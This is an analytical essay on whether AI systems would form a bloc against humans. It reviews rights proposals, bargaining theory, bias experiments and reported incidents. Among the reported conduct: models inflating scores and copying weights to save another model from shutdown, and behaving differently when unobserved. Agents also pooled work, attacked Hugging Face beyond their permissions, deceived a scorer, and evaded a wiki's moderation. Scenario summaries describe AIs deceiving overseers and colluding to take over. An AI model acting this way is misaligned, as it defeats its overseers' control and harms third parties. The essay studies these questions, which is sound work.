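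The comparison with smart people makes Barnett's case look stronger than it is. Nobody owns smart people, and most of them have relatives who are less clever. Intelligence also varies by degrees, whereas the law draws a sharp line between people and AI systems. Another commenter doubted that unity mattered much. He wrote that unless many AI systems were reliably aligned, the world might look much the same to humans whether or not AI systems formed a single coalition.

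A participant in another online debate compared AI systems to the humans who lived alongside Neanderthals. He pointed out that humans have always fought each other, and that some probably defended individual Neanderthals against human rivals, but humanity as a whole still prevailed. He thought competing AI systems might similarly agree to remove humans as a threat, as competing companies all pay taxes towards national defense. They might also let the air become unbreathable, since none of them would need to breathe.

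There is no good evidence that early humans thought of themselves as one side against the Neanderthals, who lived in small, scattered groups and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. Researchers still debate how much of the disappearance was due to competition for food, a changing climate or absorption into a larger human population, and most people outside Africa carry a little Neanderthal DNA. The comparison therefore does little to show that AI systems would feel solidarity with each other, but it suggests that humans might not be safe even if AI systems felt none, because a population can lose its land to rivals who never agreed among themselves to take it.

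If governments reacted to one AI system's crime by restricting all AI systems, they would give the others a reason to think of themselves as a group.

### Would legal rights remove the grievance?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* traces the most obvious shared grievance to property law. An owner who wants to delete an AI system can call on the courts and the police, so a system that resists has to reckon with everyone who might help the owner, and a dispute with one company becomes a dispute with humanity. Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have contract and property rights. They argue that a right not to be shut down would not be enough, because AI systems could not trust humans to keep honoring it. Trade gives both sides a continuing reason to keep the peace, and an AI system with savings has something that a court can take away. They would not grant a right to reproduce, since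 an AI system that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might no longer have trade as a reason to keep the peace.

Guive Assadi, a colleague of Barnett's at Mechanize, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that if AI systems were denied rights, the obvious sides in a war would be AI systems and humans, rather than two mixed coalitions. He cites slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people, such as the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804.

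The earlier history of Haiti, then the French colony of Saint-Domingue, supports him better than the massacre does. The people who rebelled against slavery there in 1791 did not all stay on one side. Toussaint Louverture, who became their most famous leader, fought for Spain against France, then joined the French in 1794, the year France abolished slavery. A French army landed in 1802 to retake control, and several Black generals, including Jean-Jacques Dessalines, eventually joined it. They changed sides again after learning that France was restoring slavery in its colony of Guadeloupe. Abolition had made a mixed coalition possible, and the threat of renewed slavery united former rivals against the French.

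Critics doubt that trade would protect humans for long. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a top tax lawyer should still pay someone slower to do her taxes if she can earn more in that time working for clients. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety* objected on LessWrong that AI systems cost almost nothing to copy, so they could have a specialist for every task and leave humans little to do except entertain each other. In his AXRP interview, Salib conceded that human wages could fall below what people need to live. He also conceded that if both sides could foresee when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would expect war then and so have reason to start it now.

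Assadi's version applies even if humans do no work. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he imagines three generations of AI systems, from the weak A systems to the highly capable C systems. If the others proposed robbing humans for no longer being useful, the A systems would object, because they would expect to become obsolete too. Replacement by newer models makes it harder for AI systems to unite, and here it would also give older ones a reason to protect humans. The host, Daniel Filan, replied that AI systems could rob only those who did no work. He added that humans do not spare pigs in the hope that AI systems will later spare humans. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about AI systems judging them, whereas AI systems will know from the start that successors are coming.

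*Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that property rights would protect AI systems from each other as well as from humans. Each system would own its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist, which would make shutdown much harder, as many critics fear. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance rights against each other, and that an off-switch with proper legal procedures would be at least as safe and feasible with AI rights as without them. That answers the legal objection, but Goldstein raises a strategic one elsewhere, arguing that a bargain over an off-switch is unusually hard to strike because accepting one makes an AI system weaker.

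Barnett also favors giving AI systems rights, partly because systems that could pursue their goals openly would have less need to deceive people. One critic replied that an AI system that wanted paperclips would get more of them if it could own property, and still more if it could also start a pandemic without getting caught. Rights would remove one grievance, but the conflict between AI and human goals would remain. Rights could also give AI systems money and a legal way to organize, both of which Marx's workers had to fight for. But the SPD supported the war in 1914 partly because it hoped to win political rights, which suggests that a stake in the existing order can weaken class loyalty.

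### Can a two-party theory of war describe divided parties?

Goldstein's paper on war treats AI and humanity as two sides that dispute a pot of resources. Because war would destroy some of the pot, both sides can do better by settling. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, for example, each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both should prefer a settlement that gives each more than that. Wars happen when the sides disagree about the odds or cannot trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein thinks both problems would be severe between humans and AI systems, because AI abilities are hard to measure and likely to grow quickly. The two sides would also lack obvious ways to limit a war, since AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could agree to spare in return for the safety of their own.

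When Goldstein posted the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* online, a reader objected that neither humans nor AI systems were likely to be unified. Goldstein replied that the paper discusses whether AI systems would be unified but doesn't settle the question. His argument requires only that one AI system, or several acting together, become powerful enough to compete with states. He and Salib have also suggested that treating AI systems as one player may be accurate, because the first human-level system might crowd out investment in others. That seems less likely while several companies keep building rival models.

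The bargaining model still applies to two mixed coalitions, since they too can misjudge the odds of winning or distrust each other's promises. But it no longer gives the same reasons to expect an especially dangerous war. Both coalitions would have cities and civilians, so they could agree not to attack them. Each could use its own AI systems to help assess the other side's, though it would also have to guess which members might change sides.

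Goldstein also considers a civil war in which humans and AI systems are like two ethnic groups in one country. The research on cleavages suggests that such a war would be less likely if companies, regions and professions each contained both. Goldstein proposes giving AI systems territory, or even their own democratic state, so that the two sides would have more in common and find it easier to limit a war. This might backfire, because a separate state would also cut many of the ties between AI systems and particular humans, and make AI systems the separate population that the colonial comparison assumes.

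Goldstein's worry about shifting power still applies, but it would also apply inside each coalition. The human members would have to decide whether to break with their increasingly powerful AI partners before or after defeating the enemy.

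## What have AI systems done when they could side with one another?

There is now some direct evidence about how AI systems treat each other. Researchers have run experiments in which models could favor other models, and in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI cooperated for days even though the company had meant to keep them apart.

This evidence has different implications for a war depending on whom the AI systems favored. A model might favor copies of itself, other models from the same company, or AI systems in general. Only a preference for AI systems in general would lead systems from rival makers to form an AI bloc. A preference for copies could even strengthen mixed coalitions, because the AI systems in each army would be more loyal to each other than to the enemy's. That preference would extend to the enemy's systems only if both armies used the same model.

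### Group labels in an allocation game

In the 1970s, psychologists found that people favor members of their own group even when an experimenter has just invented the groups. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a classic version of the experiment with 64 AI agents.

Each agent played a student at a school and belonged to one of two groups. It divided points between two students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 7, the middle column, gave both students 12 points, while column 1 gave 18 to one and 6 to the other. When both students belonged to the same group, the agents' average choice was close to column 7. When only one student came from the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.17, or about 15 points for the fellow member and 9 for the outsider. The bias was stronger, with an average of 2.84, in a table where each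 gain for a fellow member took fewer points from the outsider.

In another version, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that the other group consisted of humans. The agents no longer favored their own group. The averages were between 6.7 and 7 in all three tables, and did not differ significantly from the choices agents made within a group. This comparison matters most for whether AI systems would form a bloc, because the agents were choosing between AI systems and humans.

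The bias came back when the researchers interfered with the agents' beliefs. Altering some agents' profiles to say that the other group was not really human produced a small bias that faded over repeated rounds. Adding similar statements to the agents' memories had a lasting effect and lowered the average to about 3 in two of the three tables. A filter that kept unverified claims about identity out of the agents' profiles and memories removed the bias.

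Wang and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that agents may come to treat humans as an outgroup. They show favoritism between groups of AI systems. An agent that shortchanges another group it thinks is artificial is not siding with AI systems against people, since as far as it knows no people are involved. This bias could still hurt humans whom an AI system mistook for bots, which might happen often in a war full of forged messages. But if it carried over to real conflicts, it would make rival AI systems less likely to side with one another.

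It is also unclear whether the agents would treat humans as fairly with more at stake. Developers train models to treat people well, and in this experiment the agents gave up only points in a game by doing so.

### A shared taste in writing

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested decisions that companies might soon leave to AI systems. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral's Mixtral and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they took a description written by a person and had the models write others. The models then read one human and one AI description, without being told who had written which, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend.

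The models usually chose the item with the AI-written description. They chose GPT-4's descriptions 89 percent of the time for products, 78 percent for papers and 70 percent for films. Human judges chose the same descriptions 36, 61 and 58 percent of the time. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap between models and humans shrank for papers and disappeared for films. The human figures are rough because there were only 13 judges, all research assistants.

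Laurito and colleagues warn that such a bias could amount to discrimination against humans as a class. If AI agents came to handle most trade, they might gradually stop dealing with people. In the nearer term, people might have to pay for AI writing help to be considered fairly. Such help would work because the models were responding to a style rather than showing solidarity with other AIs. A seller who asked a chatbot to rewrite an advertisement would get the same advantage as an AI seller, and people who wrote their own would lose out.

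The experiment can also show whether each model preferred its own writing, because the same five models wrote and judged. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed 21,828 of the choices with this equation:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ

Here yᵢⱼ is how often model j chose model i's text over the human one. μ is the average, aᵢ measures how much all the judges favored model i's text, and bⱼ measures how much model j favored AI text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when a model judges its own text. With every model judging every other, γ is the average for models judging themselves minus the average for models judging others.

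For products the two averages were 0.788 and 0.775, a difference of about one percentage point. The difference was slightly negative for papers and about five points for films. Across all three it was about two points, which could easily be chance. When Żatuchin reassigned the judges' labels in all 120 possible ways, 17 of the arrangements gave a difference at least as large. An overall preference of five points would very probably have shown up in the data. By comparison, the models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 41 to 59 points more often than people did. OpenAI's two models showed no particular preference for each other's writing either, though a single pair of models from one company is weak evidence.

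Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses this as a competing interest. The models tested also date from 2024 or earlier. The study is still the clearest experimental evidence of a preference that extends across companies. But the preference is about prose, and preferring a kind of prose does not imply siding with its writers in a conflict. It may also come from familiarity. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, whoever wrote it.

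Other studies have found models favoring their own output. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models compare résumés, and each model tended to prefer résumés it had written to those written by humans or other models. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68 to 88 percent. The research that Żatuchin reviews is mixed. When 20 models judged pairs of equally good answers in one comparison, eight favored their own and nine marked their own down. In several other studies, models gave models from their own family an advantage of 3 to 12 points. If this kind of preference affected behavior in a conflict at all, it would divide AI systems by maker.

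Models also tend to favor AI as a subject. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, found that changing a job title to an AI-related one raised a model's salary estimate by about 10 percent, with every other detail the same. The models also tended to rank AI first when recommending fields to study or invest in. But such advice benefits the human students who follow it, and it may owe more to the enthusiasm in recent writing about AI than to any concern for AI systems.

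### Protecting another model from shutdown

An experiment at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses comes closer to solidarity, because the models disobeyed instructions for another model's sake. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) reports that the researchers tested seven models, including versions of Google's Gemini 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They put the models in situations where following an order would lead to another AI system being shut down. In one, a fictional company called OpenBrain told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server.

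Some models inflated a poorly performing system's scores to keep it above the company's shutdown threshold. Others copied the system's weights to another server. Fortune reports that a model sometimes graded honestly when it thought humans were watching but helped the other system when it thought they were not. Dawn Song, one of the Berkeley researchers, said the prompts had not mentioned protecting other models.

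The researchers were unsure why this happened. The models might have been imitating the way people protect each other. Fortune (2026) quotes the researchers as suggesting "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or "something resembling AI solidarity". The last two explanations predict different behavior in a war. A system averse to harming any agent would hesitate to attack both the enemy's people and its AI systems, while one that felt solidarity with AI would hesitate to attack only the AI systems. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would have to make a model choose between a person and another AI system, or between a system from its own maker and one from a rival.

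The fictional company, OpenBrain, shares its name with the leading AI developer in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI systems turn against people. A model that recognized the name might have acted the way it expected an AI system in that kind of story to act.

### The message board at OpenAI

The cooperation at OpenAI in July 2026 arose during a cybersecurity test, not an experiment on solidarity. Tens of thousands of agents were each supposed to work alone to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness. In perhaps a third of the tasks, that weakness did not allow a break-in, so an agent could not succeed honestly.

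The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

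On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed traces of other agents, found a way to leave them messages and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages. One newcomer wrote "OH MY GOD!" and announced that it had found other agents. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test.

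The agents quickly divided up the work. Around ten hours after the board began, its founder met an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave this successor its notes and let it take over the research. The successor became the board's main coordinator, splitting the work into projects and assigning them to other agents, who often passed parts on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the successor. When the attack on Hugging Face began, other coordinators became more important.

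The agents also developed rules. A shared file could have an "owner", and an agent could post a "hold" to stop others from changing something or a "veto" to block a plan. In one case, an owner stopped responding and its file disappeared. A teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file only once the countdown had passed without objections. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

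Other agents paid less attention to the rules. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none replied. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, suspected carelessness or malice, and rushed to undo the change. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Anyone could use any name on the board, so at least 19 agents began signing their messages with a cryptographic key. They sent 429 signed messages in total, but at least one recipient acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

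### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the board's research required an agent to risk failing its own task or end its run early so that the others could learn something. The main coordinator appointed long-running agents as recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and tried to persuade them to volunteer.

One recruit promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that the recruit had already spoiled its own chance of a good score and that the results could save hundreds of others. In its reasoning, the recruit mentioned a "gut" feeling against throwing away its remaining budget, but it decided that fairness and the value to the group mattered more. A different agent still had a very large budget when recruiters approached it. It worried about losing its chance, but it concluded that its prospects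 were probably already close to nothing, called the sacrifice "rational," and agreed.

An early volunteer ran a dangerous test and never posted again. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it.

One volunteer was told in a message to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath", the video game term for a character's irreversible death. Volunteers risked less than the word suggests. A failed experiment could end one instance's run, which was going to end anyway when its budget ran out, and the model itself would be unaffected. Many volunteers also believed that they had already failed. The agents judged themselves by success on the test, and by that standard the volunteers did have something to lose, but most had little.

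### What the agents gave as their reasons

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour, based on the agents' reasoning. An agent could have several reasons. Ninety-seven wanted access to the scoring system or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-five had been assigned the work by another agent. Only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favor. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

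Based on these numbers, the attack looks mostly like an alliance of interest. But the figure of 21 covers only the reasons for joining one project, and agents helped each other in many other ways. They usually gave away discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and explicit trades were rare. One agent, which later coordinated much of the attack, reasoned that even if it found nothing useful for itself, it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Wijk and colleagues did not notice agents leaving the shared work to others while enjoying the results, although according to Olson's theory of collective action, self-interested members of a group that size should have been tempted to do so.

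Many agents recognized that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, and one refused to join. Another avoided deleting or restarting the company's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using its unauthorized access. A third summed up its decision to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered reporting the others' behavior to a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board instead. When one agent thought of emailing a real researcher to ask for access to some data, it first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would amount to manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed.

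That veto protected someone, but the agent asked its peers for permission and accepted their answer, which shows how agents could leave their principal out of a decision. In a mixed coalition, AI systems with this habit could come to treat each other's approval as sufficient, even if they had no quarrel with the humans on their side.

### Solidarity or something narrower?

The incident can be read as solidarity because nobody told the agents to form a group, they did it against OpenAI's wishes, and some gave up a chance of success for the others. It also fits a pattern. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on July 6, and newly launched agents built another within two days. Researchers at the company told the investigators that its models had been improvising such boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have done so in other incidents.

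However, the report on July's events describes cooperation among one company's agents. About 95 percent were instances of a single research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and about 5 percent were instances of its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents therefore cooperated with more than exact copies of themselves, but not with a rival company's systems. They often understood each other's abbreviated messages immediately. The investigators think this may be because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A Chinese and an American system might take much longer to understand each other.

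The agents also had very little reason to compete. They faced the same obstacle, and one agent could succeed on the test without another failing. In a war, an AI system that shared a discovery with the enemy's systems would make its own assignment harder. The incident includes no example of an agent helping another when doing so made its own task harder.

Training may also explain part of the behavior. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain settings. Developers want this because teams of agents can finish large programming projects that a single agent cannot. An agent with this training might have treated the many assignments on the message board as instructions, even though they came from other agents and nobody at OpenAI had asked for the cooperation.

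Some agents also put their own tasks first. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments prepared to run it on itself, but estimated that doing so might make it fail its task. It removed its preparations minutes before submitting, after other agents had already taken the same risk.

Finally, the agents directed most of their deception at an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts and mark them down for cheating. They put great effort into making their work look legitimate, but OpenAI had not set up that check. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In the clearest exceptions, they sent Hugging Face harmful files with misleading descriptions. The agents' reasoning shows little interest in humans, whether as an opposing side or otherwise.

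This indifference is not very reassuring. It suggests that a large group of AI systems can act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and attack a company that has done nothing to them, without seeing humans as an enemy. But it gives little reason to expect systems from opposing armies to see each other as allies.

### Posts on a volunteer wiki

On September 4, 2026, collusion.wiki published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, in which Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen present evidence of an earlier case. AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had written about 18,000 posts on a 25-year-old German-language wiki that hardly anyone still used. The agents were working on timed research tasks, usually a series of five questions, and sometimes had only about a minute to answer the later ones. They were supposed to be able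 to read the internet but not write on it.

The agents made their first successful post on the wiki on May 24. Initially they posted lists of useful links. Activity rose sharply in mid-June, and they began to write to each other directly, ask for answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions. Some impersonated the site's moderators. When one agent noticed that an administrator was deleting pages, it made a backup that it expected to last longer. The posts almost stopped after June 22, the day after visits began from internet addresses connected with OpenAI. The researchers infer that OpenAI had found the wiki and intervened.

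The researchers think these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, agents given different work found the same solution, which makes it harder to blame the July incident on the cybersecurity test alone. Like the July incident, the wiki case is limited as evidence about an AI bloc because these agents also apparently came from one company. It is also much weaker evidence about motives, because the researchers could read the posts but not the reasoning behind them. An agent that posts an answer might be acting generously, expecting answers in return, or following a pattern it has seen on the page.

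A volunteer administrator was deleting the agents' pages, and at least one agent worked around the deletions. This was a very minor conflict between a person and a group of AI systems.

### Did the agents collude?

People who study these cases disagree about whether to call them collusion. The researchers who found the wiki posts say agents "collude" when they help each other get ahead on a task in ways their developers never meant to allow. Both cases fit that definition, and also a stricter one that counts only cooperation that the systems' principals did not want and that works against those principals. OpenAI wanted to know what each agent could do alone, and the cooperation made its test results unreliable.

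Others reserve the word "collusion" for secret agreements. Colleagues who work together openly are cooperating, and they begin to collude when they hide it from someone who would object. On this view the July incident is a doubtful case, because the agents made little effort to hide the board from people. They worried about a scorer reading their records but seem to have given little thought to a human reading the board. They tried to remove evidence of cheating from their records, and the board contained the same evidence, but the transcripts don't show them being consistent enough to infer that they wanted the board hidden too.

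Secrecy is a practical sign of collusion to look for while people can still stop AI systems, since a plot that its targets know about will probably fail. It would be a poor test if AI systems became strong enough to ignore human objections. They could then agree openly to take over, and it would be odd not to call that collusion just because everyone knew about it.

A more skeptical view is that "collusion" just means cooperation that the speaker dislikes. If one AI system reports another to its human supervisors, people call it a good monitor, but from the reported system's side, the monitor and the humans could be described as colluding against it. The word does depend on point of view, but so does "price-fixing conspiracy", which competing companies might prefer to call cooperation. Courts can still apply that term because the law states whose interests count. For AI systems, the principal's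 interests can set the standard, though in a war each side would call it collusion if its own systems contacted the enemy's, and would welcome defections by the enemy's systems.

The skeptics also point out a problem for developers. The skills the agents used on the message board, such as dividing the work and keeping promises, are the same ones an agent needs for a large programming project. An army would want its AI systems to have these skills too, so it could try to limit whom they cooperated with, but it could hardly train them to be bad at cooperating.

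Even if the agents colluded against OpenAI, that would not amount to siding with AI systems against humans, just as employees who cheat their company together have not joined a movement against employers. In both cases the agents worked against what OpenAI wanted, and in July they also harmed Hugging Face, but they were still trying to score well on the tasks OpenAI had given them.

### AI systems on the investigators' side

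Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading for the investigation, because the transcripts were often millions of words long. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, so copies of it helped humans expose what it and the other agents had done. These copies found the evidence of recruiting, rule-breaking and tampering on which much of the report relies. The investigators did not catch the copies lying, but could not rule it out.

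The investigators noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. This was subtler than the reluctance to inform on other agents that a strong loyalty to copies, or to AI systems generally, should have produced. In one case an agent had submitted a harmful change to Hugging Face under an innocent-sounding description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly because the other agents on the board had approved it.

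This could be a weak form of sympathy between AI systems, or a general habit of accepting whatever perspective a document presents. If it is a general habit, Sol might be just as uncritical of a human fraudster's diary, but the investigators did not compare the two. They also found plain mistakes. One Sol agent missed a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

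The investigators worried that Sol had made the agents seem better coordinated and better behaved than they were. Overstating their coordination would make a united group of AI systems look more likely, while overstating their good behavior would make such a group look less dangerous. A government that suspected its own AI systems of dealing with the enemy's would face a similar difficulty, because it would have far too many messages for people to read and might have to rely on another copy of the suspected system to read them.

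## Could a conflict begin with mixed sides and end with humans as the losers?

Kokotajlo predicts a sequence of events that could unfold while humans and AI systems were still fighting side by side. Rival governments come to rely on AI systems and then leave decisions to them. The AI systems negotiate with each other and agree on terms that suit themselves. Eventually their human allies stop being useful. Each step has its own requirements, and people could interrupt the sequence at any of them.

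*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes such a conflict from start to finish in unusual detail. In the scenario, an American company, OpenBrain, races a Chinese one, DeepCent, to build superintelligence. There are two endings. In the one its writers found more plausible, American and Chinese AI systems spend a year arming their countries against each other, then make peace on terms that harm humanity.

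### Relying on AI and handing over decisions

The sequence starts because neither country thinks it can safely slow down. China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, which keeps DeepCent close behind. By October 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have circumstantial evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is deceiving them and sabotaging research that might expose it. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's.

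This step requires rivals who fear each other and cannot agree to stop. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but only after it has fallen further behind, and the US president refuses because his side is winning. A later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, recommends the kind of agreement that the characters reject. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan depends on a joint regulatory regime, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a call for the two countries to agree to a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely.

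In *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It advises senior officials and lobbies for more autonomy. *AI 2027* says the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, because the oversight committee has already decided that things are probably fine. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to design terrifying weapons, and promises better ones. China's AI system makes the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Each military gives its AI system more control, so both sides in the arms race contain humans and AI systems. Each government sees its own AI system as protection against the other country.

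Delegation is dangerous only if the AI systems are misaligned and their supervisors can't tell. OpenBrain still uses older models as monitors, but Agent-4 is colluding with its successor, Agent-5, which designed much of the monitoring system. A monitor from a rival developer would be harder to corrupt. In the story, DeepCent's AI system recognizes what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same, and it could have raised the alarm if it had been loyal to Beijing. Rivalry between AI systems could therefore protect humans, but only if at least one capable system is loyal to the people it works for.

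### The deal

The two AI systems have different goals, but neither wants to fight the other, so they secretly agree to support each other's interests against humans. In 2029, with both countries full of new weapons, they propose a treaty under which each country will replace its AI system with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. International monitors watch the Americans replace their chips. Consensus-1's stated purpose is to help America, China and everyone else flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned systems.

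This is close to the merger that Dai described in 2008, with a method of enforcement added. Either side might cheat by stopping the replacement halfway or hiding some data centers, but AI 2027 argues that this would be very risky. A country that broke the agreement when the replacement was 30 percent complete would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Once Consensus-1 ran most of the country's machines, it would search for any hidden data centers.

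Such a deal requires AI systems that can bargain without their principals understanding the terms and can build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on. In an interview, AXRP's *50* (August 2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that if humans find it hard to give AI systems the right goals, AI systems might too. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, accepted that the two difficulties were probably related. But he thought Agent-4 could put at least a thousand times as much quality-adjusted effort into the problem as human researchers, and might only need to pass on goals it already had.

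That helps to explain how Agent-4 could design Agent-5. A joint successor would be harder to build, because two systems with different goals would have to approve the same design while each had a reason to deceive the other. Lifland was less confident about cooperation between such systems. He said misaligned AI systems at several companies could probably cooperate, but that this was unclear because it would depend on how similar their goals were.

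Governments could also refuse a treaty that put a single AI system in charge of both countries' defenses. A cruder agreement that limited the number of chips or weapons would give the AI systems less opportunity to write terms that favored themselves, because human inspectors could check compliance by counting.

### When human help stops mattering

Humans live very comfortably for a while after the deal. Most receive a generous basic income, and politicians and managers go through the motions of their jobs. Consensus-1 waits to be sure of success. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

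Lifland told AXRP that the point of no return comes around the end of 2027, before the treaty. The treaty settles how the AI systems will share a world that humans no longer control. If the negotiations had failed, the two systems might have gone to war, and humans would have had little say in that either. Preventing AI systems from colluding would not be enough to save humans who had already handed over their armies and industries.

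Lifland is much less sure that misaligned AI would kill all humans. He puts the chance below 50 percent, and said many of his co-authors were close to 50 percent when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would slow the AI systems' expansion only a little, so a system that cared even very slightly about humans might do it, perhaps after moving everyone to Antarctica.

In *AI 2027*, human allies become expendable because the number of robots increases rapidly. As long as AI systems need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories, each side has a practical reason to keep its human members satisfied. But by the end of 2028 in the story, new factories are producing a million robots a month, and the robot economy could double in about a year without human help. *AI 2027* compares this with the present world economy, which doubles roughly every twenty years, and with a modern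 car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. Slower growth would give humans more time to bargain and to notice that their position was getting worse.

### A closer race and a different deal

The original scenario has one American company well ahead of the others. Lifland now expects a closer race, and thinks he and his colleagues could have foreseen it if they had guessed that several companies would have similar computing power. Companies that fear each other as well as China might take more risks. But a closer race could also produce a wider variety of AI systems, some of them aligned.

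Steven Veld explores this possibility in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the scenario, an AI system called Agent-4 expects its developer, OpenBrain, to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and forms an alliance with China's leading AI system. Later it publishes its weights and tells leaders in several dozen countries that the United States shut it down for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. The United States and its allies rely on Elara-3, an aligned system from one of OpenBrain's competitors, so both coalitions contain humans and AI systems.

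An Iranian drone swarm then attacks a data center belonging to Elara-3's developer, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The three AI systems negotiate an arms-control treaty and agree to leave Earth to Elara-3 and divide the rest of the universe. The Chinese system gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 gets 25 percent to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while the other two tell their own governments about the treaty but not about the division of space. Decades later the Chinese government falls, having realized too late that its AI allies had betrayed it.

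The humans in the two coalitions therefore fare very differently. The Americans do fairly well because the AI system negotiating for them is loyal, while China's leaders end up somewhat like the Tlaxcalans, who helped win a war and then lost control of the settlement. Similarly, in the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, an aligned American AI system trades resources in deep space for the cooperation of a weaker, misaligned Chinese system.

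Veld thinks an aligned system benefits from human support and from telling the truth, whereas a misaligned one can break laws and act without waiting for permission. Kokotajlo found the scenario's events "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out. He also admitted a flaw in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 lets humans shut it down without a fight.

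Veld was surprised that his story also ended with a jointly designed Consensus-1. He had tried an ending without it and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He could not tell whether this revealed something about the world or only the limits of his imagination. A reader objected, in a comment published by AI Futures Project, that humans would not really remain in charge once Consensus-1 enforced the treaty. The two scenarios came from the same organization and the second borrowed the idea from the first, so their similar endings are weak evidence that real AI systems would make such a deal.

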